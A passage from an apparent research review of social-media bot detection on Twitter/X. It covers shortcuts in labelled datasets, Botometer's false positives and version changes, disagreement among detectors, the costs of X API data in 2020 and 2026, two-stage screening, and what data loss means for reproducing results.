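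Shortcuts can also favour behavioural data. According to Hays and colleagues, suspicious repost timing helped to identify the bots in the rtbust dataset, and the best detector on that dataset also uses repost timing. Behavioural data have their clearest advantage in detecting coordinated reposters, but the way the bots were labelled may account for some of that advantage.

*Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection* (2018) reported some of the highest accuracy figures for profile data. Kudugunta and Ferrara's account-level detector used the same ten profile fields as Ferrara's detector for the French election. They trained and tested it on 3,474 humans and 4,912 bots from cresci-17. A random forest had an AUC of 0.98, and AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, reached 99.8% accuracy after some changes to the data.

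The changes added synthetic accounts to the smaller class and removed accounts whose nearest neighbours mostly had the opposite label. If researchers do this before setting the test accounts aside, the test becomes easier because the ambiguous accounts are gone. But the AUC of 0.98 came from the unaltered data, so the dataset was easy anyway. Kudugunta and Ferrara themselves said that the task did not seem particularly hard on these accounts.

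The bots came from just three campaigns, which promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome, an app called Talnts and products on Amazon. The humans were people who had posted about earthquakes. Telling these groups apart is much easier than telling bots from humans in general.

Feng and colleagues later rebuilt the detector and trained it separately on each of nine datasets, where its F1 averaged 0.62. The table compares its scores with the F1 from flagging every account as a bot.

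| Dataset | Share of bots | F1 if every account is flagged | F1 of the rebuilt detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| midterm-18 | 84% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| cresci-17, all groups | 76% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| cresci-15 | 63% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| TwiBot-20 | 56% | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| cresci-stock | 53% | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| rtbust | 51% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| gilani-17 | 44% | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| botometer-feedback | 27% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
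| TwiBot-22 | about 29% of the test accounts | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The drop shows how unusual the original selection of accounts was. The detector had trained on accounts from every dataset, so the drop is not a failure to generalise to unseen datasets.

Profile data can also yield a higher F1 than 0.62, since Yang and colleagues' forest averaged 0.76 in the same benchmark. The 0.62 average also includes a score for cresci-stock that is probably wrong. The benchmark reports 77.5% accuracy on that dataset, and with 53% bots, that accuracy implies an F1 of at least 0.73. Correcting the score would raise the average to about 0.65, still far below what the original results suggested.

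### The effect of a low share of bots

Even with perfect labels, precision would fall when bots are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector finds 80% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the humans. It flags 80 bots and 45 of the 900 humans, so only 80 of the 125 flagged accounts, or 64%, are bots. The table shows how the same detector would do with other shares of bots.

| Share of bots | Precision | F1 |
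|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.24 |

In many published tests, about half the accounts are bots, as in the first row. Most real samples are probably closer to the other rows.

Someone who only wants to know how many bots there are can correct for false positives:

share of bots = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

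In the example with 100 bots, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is correct. But the recall and the false-positive rate have to come from labelled accounts. If the detector wrongly flags 8% of humans in the new sample instead of 5%, it flags 152 accounts, and the formula gives a share of 13.6%, which overstates the number of bots by more than a third.

### Botometer's false positives

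In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested version 3 of Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The humans included 1,018 members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bots were self-declared. Another 1,462 humans and 699 bots came from a dataset that Botometer's developers had labelled by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser requested scores for every account daily from March to early June 2019.

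Overall, Botometer had an AUC of 0.85. Its precision in practice was estimated by resampling the accounts so that 15% were bots and using a threshold of 0.76, taken from an earlier study of German politics. Precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.20. In a sample of 1,000 accounts, Botometer would flag 30 of the 150 bots and about 21 of the 850 humans (2.5%). Those humans would make up 41% of the accounts labelled as bots.

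Botometer's AUC was 0.93 for telling the self-declared bots from US politicians, but 0.77 for telling the same bots from German politicians. At the 0.76 threshold, precision in the German comparison was 0.24 and recall was 0.10. This was Botometer's language-independent score, so English word features can't be the cause. Most of the wrongly flagged politicians had hardly used their accounts, so some of the apparent language problem may be a problem with inactive accounts.

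Scores also changed over time. During the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots scored above 0.76 at some times and below it at others, as did 7% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the US politicians. A study that collected its scores on a single day could have produced a noticeably different list of bots if it had collected them a month later.

### The Botometer team's response

Botometer's developers responded that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians with scores above 0.76 and found signs of automation in only one, who had set up her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter automatically. The developers also added politicians and bots from the study to the training data for version 4. This probably improved Botometer's scores for these accounts, but the accounts can no longer serve as an independent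 test.

In *Botometer 101*, Yang and colleagues accept that Botometer makes mistakes, especially with inactive accounts and languages other than English. They object to critics who select small groups of accounts with many false positives and conclude that no bot detector is valid. Their objection is fair for any test that uses only politicians, who aren't typical users. But Rauchfleisch and Kaiser wanted researchers to check Botometer's results by hand before relying on them, not to reject it altogether.

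Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers label a sample of the accounts they are studying and choose the threshold that works best on it. If that isn't possible, they recommend repeating the analysis with several thresholds.

The score threshold for counting an account as a likely bot can reverse the result of a comparison. One study compared posts about two cryptocurrencies, $SHIB and $FLOKI, with posts about Apple shares, $AAPL. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots wrote a larger share of the cryptocurrency posts, but at 0.7 they wrote a larger share of the Apple posts. Many cryptocurrency posts came from accounts with scores around 0.6, while the Apple posts had more authors with scores close to 1.

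Yang and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the full distribution of scores between groups, which doesn't require a threshold and is less affected by errors in individual scores. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against this because the distributions differed between their groups even when the share of bots was the same.

The objection is strongest for comparisons across languages or types of user. If humans in one group tend to score higher than humans in another, the first group will seem to contain more bots even if neither contains any. The method is safer for groups that differ only in the topic they post about, and checking a sample by hand is still the best way to find out whether that is the only difference.

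### Three detectors and eight shared accounts

Without labels, researchers can at least check whether different detectors agree. Schuchard and Crooks (2021), in *Insights into elections*, collected 43.5 million posts from the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections and ran three detectors on the 3.2 million accounts that had written them:

- Botometer flagged 121,780 accounts.
- Bot-hunter, a random forest from Carnegie Mellon University, flagged 130,553.
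- DeBot, which looks for accounts that repeatedly act at the same time, flagged 20,605.

The three detectors flagged 254,492 different accounts between them, but only eight were flagged by all three. The table compares the overlaps with those expected if each detector had picked the same number of accounts at random.

| Detectors | Accounts flagged by all of them | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
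| Botometer and Bot-hunter | 16,565 | About 5,000 |
| DeBot and Bot-hunter | 1,477 | About 840 |
| DeBot and Botometer | 388 | About 780 |
| All three | 8 | About 32 |

Botometer and Bot-hunter agreed more often than chance would predict, but each missed most of the accounts the other flagged. DeBot and Botometer agreed less often than chance would predict.

Some of the disagreement comes from the study's design. Schuchard and Crooks used a high threshold of 0.80 for Botometer and Bot-hunter, which reduces the number of bots each can find. If three detectors each independently found 20% of all bots, all three would find the same bot in only 0.8% of cases. Botometer also couldn't score suspended or deleted accounts. For DeBot, the team could only look up accounts in an archive of bots that DeBot had already found.

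Schuchard and Crooks conclude that different detectors find different types of bots, and recommend using several. That is plausible for DeBot, which looks for synchronised activity that Botometer isn't designed to detect. But the accounts have no labels, so many of the 254,492 flagged accounts could also be false positives, and combining detectors adds their errors together. Either way, the estimated share of bots depends heavily on the detector, ranging from 0.6% of accounts with DeBot alone to 3.8% with Botometer and 7.9% with all three combined.

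### Newer labelled data

Newer detectors aren't always tested on better datasets. *RoGBot* (2025) evaluates a graph-based detector on cresci-15, cresci-17 and pan-19. Hays and colleagues' small decision trees reached 92% to 98% accuracy on these three datasets, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a complex model is useful.

*Pioneering Bot Detection on Polish Reddit at the Comment Level* (Matyjaszek, 2026) describes a more carefully labelled dataset of 40,791 comments by 1,418 users. The annotator first judged each user from the username and the text and timing of the comments, and recorded a confidence level. The annotator then checked the user's live profile before making a final decision. If the account no longer existed, the annotator searched Reddit for other people's discussions of it.

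The procedure also allowed for accounts that people and software share. Four users in the dataset had both human and automated comments, so each of their comments was labelled separately. Most Twitter datasets would have given each such account a single label.

However, the way Matyjaszek selected the comments may have created a new shortcut. A comment entered the dataset only if it contained a phrase such as "I'm a bot" or "beep boop", or if its author's username contained the letters "bot". This finds mostly bots that declare themselves. It also makes the humans unusual, because some were included only for having names with words such as "bottle" or "both". One of the classifiers' features checks for such words, which can help to recognise humans in this dataset but not the many Reddit users whose names don't contain "bot".

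## What each kind of detector costs to run

For both kinds of detector, getting the data costs far more than analysing it. In 2020, Twitter gave researchers profiles and posts for free but limited how fast they could collect them. X now charges for every profile and post, so the main obstacle has changed from waiting time to money.

### Waiting times in 2020

Botometer could check 43,200 accounts per day, so a million accounts took 23 days. Looking up the profiles of a million accounts took less than three hours, because Twitter allowed lookups of 8.6 million profiles per day.

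Both daily figures match X's rate limits for the older version of its API. An app could make 450 searches every 15 minutes, or 43,200 a day, and needed one search to find an account's mentions. A program with a user's authorisation could make 900 profile lookups every 15 minutes, each returning 100 profiles, for a total of 8.64 million profiles a day.

Fetching mentions slowed Botometer more than fetching timelines did. An app could request 1,500 timelines every 15 minutes, or 144,000 a day, so a detector that used timelines without mentions could have checked a million accounts in a week.

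Teams could also collect data faster by getting more people to authorise their app, because each user had a separate allowance of calls. With ten users, a limit of 900 calls rose to 9,000.

### Botometer's prices in 2020

Twitter's data were free, but Botometer charged its heavier users. In *Botometer updates*, Menczer (2020) announced that the free version of Botometer's API would close on 1 May. Its rate limit had changed without the team's knowledge when the service moved to a new host, and some users had overloaded the server with requests. In September, CNetS introduced three new plans.

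| Plan | Monthly fee | Version 4 requests per day | Price of extra version 4 requests | BotometerLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC | None listed | 500 | – | Not included |
| PRO | None | 2,000 | $1 per 1,000 | Not included |
| ULTRA | $50 | 17,280 | $1 per 1,000 | 200 bulk requests per day, then $1 per 100 |

Each version 4 request covered one account, while a bulk BotometerLite request covered up to 100. Extra accounts therefore cost a tenth of a cent each with version 4 and a hundredth of a cent each with BotometerLite.

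Scoring a million accounts with Botometer version 4 on the ULTRA plan would have cost about $650, including $600 for the 600,000 requests above the daily allowance. This assumes the researcher collected data as fast as Twitter allowed, which would have taken 23 days. BotometerLite could have scored the same accounts in one day for $148.

For 10,000 accounts, the behaviour-based detector, Botometer version 4, was cheaper than the profile-only BotometerLite. A researcher on the PRO plan could score them with version 4 for free over five days, or for $8 in one day, whereas BotometerLite was available only with the $50 subscription. Someone who trained their own random forest on profile data alone would have avoided that fee.

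### Subscriptions from 2023

The company ended free API access in February 2023 and introduced monthly subscriptions in March, according to TechCrunch's *X is testing a pay-per-use pricing model for its API* (2025). The change ended the live version of Botometer. Its successor, Botometer X, provides only scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Botometer X Python API*.

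The cheapest subscription, Basic, started at $100 a month. X later doubled the price and raised the allowance from 10,000 posts to 15,000, according to TechRadar's *X is ramping up the cost of its basic API tier*. The next plan up, Pro, cost $5,000, and Enterprise started at $42,000. The table shows how many timelines of 200 posts each allowance covered, with the 2026 pay-per-use terms for comparison.

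| Plan | Monthly price | Posts per month | Price per post | Timelines per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 2023 | $100 | 10,000 | 1.0 cent | 50 |
| Basic, after the increase | $200 | 15,000 | 1.3 cents | 75 |
| Pro | $5,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 cents | 5,000 |
| Pay-per-use, 2026 | None | Up to 3,000,000 | 0.5 cents | Up to 15,000 |

The gap between Basic and Pro was awkward for academic studies. A researcher studying 1,000 accounts needed 200,000 posts, which would have taken more than a year to collect on Basic. Pro cost $5,000, and the study would have used a fifth of its post allowance.

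X began testing pay-per-use pricing in 2025 and made it the default for new developers in February 2026, according to Xpoz's *Understanding Twitter API Pricing Tiers and Alternatives* (2026). Xpoz sells a competing service, so it has an interest in making X look expensive, but Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, describes the same change in X's developer terms. Those 1,000 timelines now cost $1,000, without a subscription.

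### Pay-per-use prices in 2026

In its July 2026 price list, X charges $0.005 per post, $0.010 per user object and $0.010 per account in a follower or friend list. Xpoz checked the list again on 4 October and found the same prices. X charges per item returned, so requesting 100 profiles in one call saves time but still costs $1.

The table applies these prices to 10,000 accounts. The waiting times use the per-app limits in TweetScout's *X (Twitter) API Rate Limits in 2026* (2026). They also account for the newer API's limit of 100 timeline posts per call, half the old API's limit, according to X's comparison of the two.

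| Data for 10,000 accounts | Items | Cost | Calls | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 10,000 user objects | $100 | 100 | Minutes |
| 200 recent posts each | 2 million posts | $10,000 | 20,000 | About half an hour |
| 100 mentions each | 1 million posts | $5,000 | 10,000 | About 5.5 hours |
| 300 followers and 300 friends each | 6 million list entries | $60,000 | 20,000 | About 8 hours per list |

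A profile-only detector therefore costs $100 in data, and one that also uses 200 posts per account costs $10,100. Adding 100 mentions per account, as a detector like Botometer might, brings the total to $15,100. Botometer also used the profiles of accounts that mentioned or reposted the account being checked. The old API supplied those profiles with the posts, but X may now charge for them.

These totals are upper limits, because many accounts have fewer posts and mentions. X charges only for the posts it returns, so an account with 40 posts costs $0.21, including its profile. Bought followers tend to post little, so they are cheap to investigate.

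The time needed to collect data has hardly changed. Botometer's data for 10,000 accounts took about 5.5 hours to collect in 2020, and the limit on mentions still allows 450 calls per app every 15 minutes. The limit on follower lists has risen from 15 calls per 15 minutes to 300. Listing the 512,292 followers of @TwitterDev, the example account from X's documentation, now takes less than half an hour but would cost $5,123.

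Profile lookups haven't become slower either. A program with one user's authorisation can still request 8.64 million profiles a day, but that would cost $86,400.

X also caps how many posts a pay-per-use customer can read per month. The cap was 2 million in mid-2026, and X's pricing page listed it as 3 million in late November. X's list of requests that count towards the cap includes timelines and mentions but not user lookups. With a cap of 3 million, a researcher can collect 200 posts each from 15,000 accounts a month, or from 10,000 if they also collect 100 mentions of each account. Anyone who needs more has to negotiate an Enterprise contract, for which X publishes no price.

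The cap makes a large behavioural study impractical without such a contract. Collecting the profiles of a million accounts costs $10,000 and takes less than three hours. Collecting their timelines would cost another $1 million and take five and a half years under the cap.

Buying 50 posts per account instead of 200 cuts the cost of a timeline from $1 to $0.25, but makes the estimates less precise. If half of an account's posts contain links, the margin of error for its link rate is about 7 percentage points with 200 posts and 14 with 50, treating the posts as a random sample. Fifty posts are probably enough to tell an account that posts links constantly from one that rarely does, but not to find groups of accounts with similar posting times.

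### Whether profiles still come free with posts

The old API included the author's user object with every post. In the current API, a program has to request the author's profile along with the post, using what X calls an expansion. The response then contains the post and the user object in separate parts.

X's documentation doesn't state whether the expansion costs extra. Its general rule is to charge for each "resource returned in the response", and it lists users as billable resources. Taken literally, a post would cost $0.005 and its author's profile another $0.010, so adding the profile would triple the price.

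Vendors that sell access to X data read the rule the same way. Xpoz budgets $5 for 1,000 posts and $10 for the authors' profiles. TweetScout's *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026* (2026) states that the Basic plan included user data, while pay-per-use charges for it separately. Neither source is as reliable as a statement from X, but researchers should budget for the extra charge.

A developer could test for two cents whether profiles still come free with posts. They would request one post without its author, then a different post with its author, and check how much credit each request used. If the second request costs $0.015, profiles are no longer free.

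If X does charge for them, the cost depends on how many authors the posts have and when the team collects them. X normally charges only once for the same item within a day, measured in Coordinated Universal Time. Suppose a team collects 100,000 posts by 10,000 authors:

- If it collects everything in one day, the posts cost $500 and the profiles $100.
- If it collects the posts over ten days and every author appears each day, the profiles cost $1,000.
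- If it saves only the authors' ID numbers and looks up each profile once at the end, the profiles cost $100 again.

With the last option, X may have suspended some of the accounts by the end of the collection period, and others may have changed their profiles. Bots are especially likely to disappear, so the team could save $900 but lose the accounts it most wants to study.

Reposts could cost even more. A team that wants the repost, the original post and both authors' profiles would pay up to $0.03 for what the old API delivered free as a single item. Posts saved before 2023 already contain their authors' profiles, so they cost nothing more to analyse.

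### Computing costs

A profile-only detector needs hardly any computing power. Yang and colleagues timed their 20-feature random forest on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory and an Intel Core i7-3770, a processor from 2012. It took about 0.0001 seconds per account, or less than two minutes for a million accounts. At that speed, the computer could have handled almost 900 million posts a day, more than the roughly 500 million that Twitter's public users were producing.

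Version 4 of Botometer took about 1,000 times as long, up to a tenth of a second per account, but at that rate 10,000 accounts would still take only 17 minutes.

Graph neural networks need far more computing power. Feng and colleagues collected 88 million posts for the million accounts in TwiBot-22. If a graphics processor handles 1,000 posts per second, it needs about a day to run RoBERTa, the language model BotRGCN uses, on all of them.

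Memory is another problem. The standard version of RoBERTa produces 768 numbers per text, which take up about 3 KB. For a million accounts, storing one set for each account's description and another for the average of its posts takes about 6 GB, which is most of the memory in Yang and colleagues' desktop. Storing a separate set for every post would take about 270 GB.

Training adds to this because each account's values depend on its contacts and their contacts, and the computer has to store the intermediate results for all of them. If these results don't fit in a graphics processor's memory, the researcher can train on small samples of the network, but this leaves out some of the links that a graph model is meant to use.

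TwiBot-22's complete network is larger still because it also includes posts, lists and hashtags as points, for a total of 93 million points and 170 million links. BotRGCN avoids most of this network by using only accounts and follow relationships.

Even so, the data would probably cost more than the hardware. A graph model that scores an account with 100 contacts may also need the contacts' posts, which would add $100 at 200 posts each. TwiBot-20 gives a more realistic figure of $14 per labelled account, compared with one cent for a profile. Its 33.5 million posts would cost about $167,000 today, and only 11,826 of its roughly 230,000 accounts have labels. The posts in TwiBot-22 would cost $441,000 and take two and a half years to collect under the monthly cap.

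### Two-stage screening

Researchers can combine the two kinds of detector by scoring all the profiles first and buying timelines only for the accounts that look suspicious. Bot-hunter, the Carnegie Mellon detector that Schuchard and Crooks used on the midterm accounts, suits this approach because its lower tiers work with a profile and its higher tiers add the timeline and then the account's contacts. De Nicola and colleagues suggest a similar process, in which a general-purpose detector picks out unusual accounts and specialised methods then look for coordination among them.

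With 10,000 accounts, two-stage screening could work like this:

1. Buy all 10,000 profiles for $100 and score them with a profile-only detector.
2. Rank the accounts by score and keep the top 1,000.
3. Buy 200 posts for each of these, at a total of $1,000.
4. Run a behaviour-based detector on the 1,000 accounts and treat the other 9,000 as human.

The total is $1,100 instead of $10,100. The screening adds nothing to the data bill, because most behaviour-based detectors need the profiles anyway.

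This saving comes with lower recall, because a bot is found only if both stages flag it. If the top tenth contains 80% of the bots and the second detector recognises 90% of those, the overall recall is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

The table assumes that 500 of the 10,000 accounts are bots and that the second detector wrongly flags 5% of humans. The profile-only column shows what would happen if the researcher flagged the top tenth of accounts.

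| | Profile only | Two stages | Timelines for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of data | $100 | $1,100 | $10,100 |
| Bots found | 400 | 360 | 450 |
| Humans flagged | 600 | 30 | 475 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

Two-stage screening finds fewer bots than either detector alone but wrongly flags far fewer genuine accounts. Buying every account's timeline finds another 90 bots for an extra $9,000, or $100 per additional bot. That may be worthwhile for an investigation that needs to identify every member of a network, but hardly for removing automated accounts from a survey of public opinion.

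The precision of 0.92 is probably optimistic. The 600 humans reach the second stage because their profiles resemble those of bots, and their behaviour may be unusual too. If the second detector flags 20% of them instead of 5%, precision falls to 0.75.

The overall recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the second detector's recall among bots that passed the first stage, which can differ from its recall among all bots. If the second detector finds 90% of *all* bots, the overall recall could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80. It is 0.80 if the first stage has already rejected every bot that the second detector would miss.

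The number of accounts sent to the second stage affects both the cost and how many bots can be found. If 2,000 of the 10,000 accounts were bots, the top 1,000 could contain at most half of them, however good the profile-only detector was. Each additional 1,000 accounts adds $1,000, so a researcher who expects many bots might buy timelines for the top 3,000 and pay $3,100 in total.

The first stage also has to work on the type of bot being sought. Yang and colleagues' random forest had an AUC of 0.99 on the midterm accounts and 0.60 on the Italian reposters. If the scores of bots and humans were normally distributed with the same spread, and 5% of accounts were bots, the highest-scoring tenth of accounts would contain about 95% of the bots at an AUC of 0.99 but only 17% at 0.60, compared with 10% if accounts were chosen at random. Screening by profile would therefore save money on coordinated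 reposters but discard most of them.

A few coordinated bots that reach the second stage may still help a researcher find the rest. If 8 members of a group of 50 get that far and repost the same accounts at the same times, the researcher can look for other accounts that reposted the same material, whatever their profile scores.

Researchers can also check how many bots the first stage misses by buying timelines for a random sample of the rejected accounts. In the example, 100 of the 9,000 rejected accounts are bots, so a sample of 500 would cost $500 and contain five or six bots on average. That is too few for a precise estimate, but finding 50 would show that the screening had failed.

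## Which results can be reproduced when access ends

X sells data about accounts as they are today. If the accounts in an older study have since changed or disappeared, researchers cannot buy the original data, so repeating the study depends on what data someone saved and which tools still run.

A detector needs data from the platform, needs the platform to keep publishing the profile fields behind its features, and may need an outside service to calculate its scores. BotometerLite, for example, can score a user object saved years ago, but a researcher who runs it through Indiana University's API still depends on the university's server. Someone who trains their own random forest on the same 20 features needs neither X nor the university, as long as their saved user objects contain the fields those features require.

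| Detector | Data needed for each account | Outside scoring service | Profile fields needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botometer version 4 | Recent profile, posts and mentions | Yes | Some, among over 1,000 features |
| BotometerLite through Indiana University's API | One user object, which can be old | Yes | Those behind its 20 features |
| A researcher's own forest with the same 20 features | One user object, which can be old | No | Those behind its 20 features |
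| BotArtist | One user object, which can be old | No | Only fields found in both versions of Twitter's API |
| De Nicola and colleagues' timeline features | Posts, which can be old | No | None |
| RTbust | Times of reposts and original posts, which can be old | No | None |
| BotRGCN | Profile, posts and follow links, which can be old | No | 17 properties and the description |

### What happened to Botometer

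Botometer's users had trouble repeating their results well before Twitter closed its API. Version 4 replaced version 3 in September 2020, and CNetS told existing subscribers that they would have to subscribe again to use it. The new version dropped one of version 3's eight training datasets and added seven others. Yang and colleagues warn that scores from different versions are usually not comparable.

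Suppose a team measured the share of bots in a discussion with Botometer version 3 in 2019 and with version 4 in 2021. In the developers' tests on six unfamiliar datasets, version 3 found 42% of the bots on average and version 4 found 84%. If 10% of the accounts were bots in both years, the team would find bots making up 4.2% of accounts in 2019 and 8.4% in 2021, before counting false positives, and might report that the share had doubled when it had not changed.

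Botometer's live service ended in mid-2023. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed its server logs, which record 250.8 million queries about 99.2 million accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. Checks by ordinary users fell from about 520 a day in June 2023 to zero by early July. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) gives an earlier end date, 31 May, which fits the cut-off date of the data that Botometer's successor uses.

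Zuckerman (2023), in *kai cheng yang the social bots are coming*, reported a talk in which Yang warned that later versions of Botometer would have to be much less powerful. As he predicted, the successor, Botometer X, is more limited and only looks up scores based on data from before June 2023. According to the package documentation on Libraries.io, a user sends a list of account IDs or screen names and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each account, with the time it was calculated. The scores come from BotometerLite, which uses only profile data, so the best-known behaviour-based detector no longer supplies behaviour-based scores.

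Some users of Botometer X seem not to know that its scores come from BotometerLite, which doesn't read posts. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026) describes Botometer X as evaluating more than 1,000 features, including language, and therefore discusses whether the bots and humans in its sample might differ in wording only because Botometer used language to classify them. That problem shouldn't arise with BotometerLite, but the paper's bot labels also rest on much less evidence than its description suggests.

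*Duplicating Deceit* (2025), a study of accounts that copied misinformation in India, flagged 44 of 5,493 accounts because their raw score and Complete Automation Probability both exceeded 0.9. It names Botometer X as the source, but the documented response from Botometer X doesn't include a Complete Automation Probability, which was a feature of versions 3 and 4. Anyone trying to repeat the study would first have to find out which model produced the numbers.

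Archived scores also have the wrong date for many studies. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* used them for about 28,900 accounts that had posted at least ten times about COVID-19. An account that posted in 2020 but was scored in May 2023 may have changed hands in between. The scores are still useful for a rough check. In the top 1% of scores, 17.8% of the accounts had a word such as "bot", "science" or "preprint" in their name, compared with less than 1% in the bottom 1%. Accounts created after May 2023 have no archived score.

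### Whether Botometer X can score a researcher's own data

A researcher with saved user objects would rather get new scores from them than look up old ones, and this was possible before 2023. *Swinging in the States* (2023) sent stored posts to BotometerLite, which took the author's profile from each post without contacting Twitter.

It is unclear whether Botometer still calculates new scores from data that the user provides. Indiana University's undated catalogue entry, *Botometer Pro Api*, mentions this as well as archived scores. However, the package documentation describes only lookups by ID or name, and Elmas, writing in September 2026, describes Botometer X as a source of past scores. A researcher should test the service with a saved user object before planning a study around it.

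Researchers who install the Python package still depend on the server, because the package only sends requests and doesn't contain the model. *Open Source*, the code list of OSoMe, the Indiana University observatory that maintains Botometer, includes newer detection code that researchers can download. That code uses the content of posts to look for AI-powered bots, so it can't replace BotometerLite for someone who has only profiles.

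### Scoring accounts that no longer exist

A detector can use the user object in a stored post to score an account as it was when it posted, even if Twitter suspended the account the next day.

The growth rates have to use the account's age on the date of the post. Suppose an account was 60 days (1,440 hours) old when it posted on 1 November 2018, and its user object recorded 2,880 posts. Its rate was two posts an hour, which is high. A program that used the account's age in December 2026 instead would get about 0.04 posts an hour, and the account would look almost inactive.

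*Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (2022) scored the user object in each stored post with BotometerLite and averaged the scores for each account. Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd snapshot, but it can also hide a change of behaviour, since an account that scored 0.2 for half its posts and 0.8 for the other half gets the same 0.5 as an account that scored 0.5 throughout. Keeping the individual scores would preserve the difference.

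Other teams can reuse existing scores without calling any service. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) combined 315 million posts about Brazilian politics, from August 2018 to June 2022, with an existing file of BotometerLite scores. The two files share post IDs, so matching them was simple. The study classified accounts at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and anyone with both files could apply another, such as 0.6.

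Live detectors lose a lot of accounts by comparison, including a third of those in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*. The accounts that people found most suspicious are especially likely to be missing. In August 2026, Elmas looked up 801 accounts, each of which at least five Botometer users had checked on a single day. These accounts tended to have higher bot scores than other checked accounts. X had suspended 22.3% of them, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all the accounts that ordinary users had checked. In total, 41.2% of the 801 were unreachable, so a live detector running today would miss them.

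Researchers who saved no data may find old profiles in public archives. Elmas took 3.2 billion posts from September 2020 to January 2023 from the Internet Archive's copy of a 1% sample of public posts. Of the 834,749 accounts that ordinary users had checked with Botometer, 82.3% appeared in the sample at least once, which is enough for a profile-only detector.

### BotArtist's 10.9 million profiles

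*BotArtist* gives the largest example of scoring stored profiles. Its dataset covers 10,929,533 accounts that took part in discussions of Russia's war in Ukraine between 23 February 2022 and 23 June 2023. BotArtist needs only a user object, so it could classify all of them without fetching any timelines. Its code is public, and researchers can run it on their own computers.

The public version of the dataset contains only numerical features, such as name lengths and follower counts, and BotArtist's prediction for each account. It omits the profiles to protect the account owners. Anonymised IDs link the accounts to a separate public collection of 127 million posts.

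Researchers can use these files to recalculate the share of predicted bots, compare what predicted bots and humans posted, or train a different classifier on the same features. They can't check a prediction by looking at the account's name or description, and they can't run BotometerLite on the data. At most 15 of BotometerLite's 20 features are available, because BotArtist's 49 candidate features don't include likes, likes per hour, the two design settings or the likelihood of the screen name.

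The labels in the paper's dataset are BotArtist's predictions. BotArtist's F1 was 0.64 on the pooled test accounts from nine datasets, so a detector trained on these labels would also learn BotArtist's mistakes. The dataset is best for repeating or extending an analysis of the war discussion and much less suitable for measuring a new detector's accuracy.

### Why few archives can do the same for behaviour

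A behaviour-based detector can use saved posts, but only if someone saved enough of them from each account, and the largest collections have the fewest per account. The table combines figures from *BotArtist* on the Ukraine collection and on the four benchmark datasets that contain posts.

| Collection | Accounts | Posts | Posts per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-15 | 5,301 | 2.8 million | 533 |
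| cresci-17 | 14,368 | 6.6 million | 462 |
| TwiBot-20 | 229,580 | 33.5 million | 146 |
| TwiBot-22 | 1,000,000 | 88.2 million | 88 |
| Ukraine war discussion | 10,929,533 | 127.3 million | 12 |

Twelve posts are too few to estimate proportions reliably. They are also all about the war, so they may not represent the rest of an account's activity. A bot that posts about football all day and occasionally reposts a headline from Ukraine would look like a casual news reader.

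The Internet Archive's sample contains, on average, only two of an account's 200 latest posts, so the gaps between consecutive posts can't be calculated. A topic-based collection can still support methods such as RTbust, which doesn't need complete timelines, if it includes every repost on the topic and the time of each.

### How shared datasets decay

Twitter's terms stopped researchers from sharing complete datasets but allowed them to share the ID number of each post. Bastos (2025), in *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs*, describes the usual workaround, called rehydration, in which the recipient sent the IDs to Twitter's API and got back the posts that still existed. The API did not indicate whether a post or its metadata had changed in the meantime.

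Rehydration was also slow. Bastos gives a limit of 150 requests an hour, with up to 100 posts each. At that rate, rehydrating the 315 million Brazilian posts would have taken about two years and five months. Under X's current cap of 3 million posts a month, it would take almost nine years.

Many labelled bot datasets also contain only IDs and labels. De Nicola and colleagues took six of them, with average account creation dates in 2018 or 2019, and downloaded the accounts in July 2020.

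| Dataset | Accounts | Originally | July 2020 | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market accounts | Bots | 18,508 | 6,842 | 63% |
| | Humans | 7,479 | 5,880 | 21% |
| Vendor (fake followers) | Bots | 1,088 | 699 | 36% |
| rtbust | Bots | 391 | 315 | 19% |
| | Humans | 368 | 317 | 14% |
| Botwiki (self-declared) | Bots | 704 | 664 | 6% |
| Celebrity | Humans | 5,970 | 5,649 | 5% |
| Verified | Humans | 2,000 | 1,974 | 1% |

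Bots disappeared faster than humans in the two datasets that contain both, and bots that hid their nature disappeared faster than self-declared ones. In the stock-market dataset, the share of bots fell from 71% to 54%. Labelling every account a bot would have given an F1 of 0.83 on the original dataset but only 0.70 on the remaining accounts, so F1 scores from the two versions can't be compared.

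The surviving bots are also a biased sample, because neither Twitter nor their owners had removed them. They may be harder to detect than the bots that are gone, or easier if Twitter left some alone because they were obviously automated and harmless.

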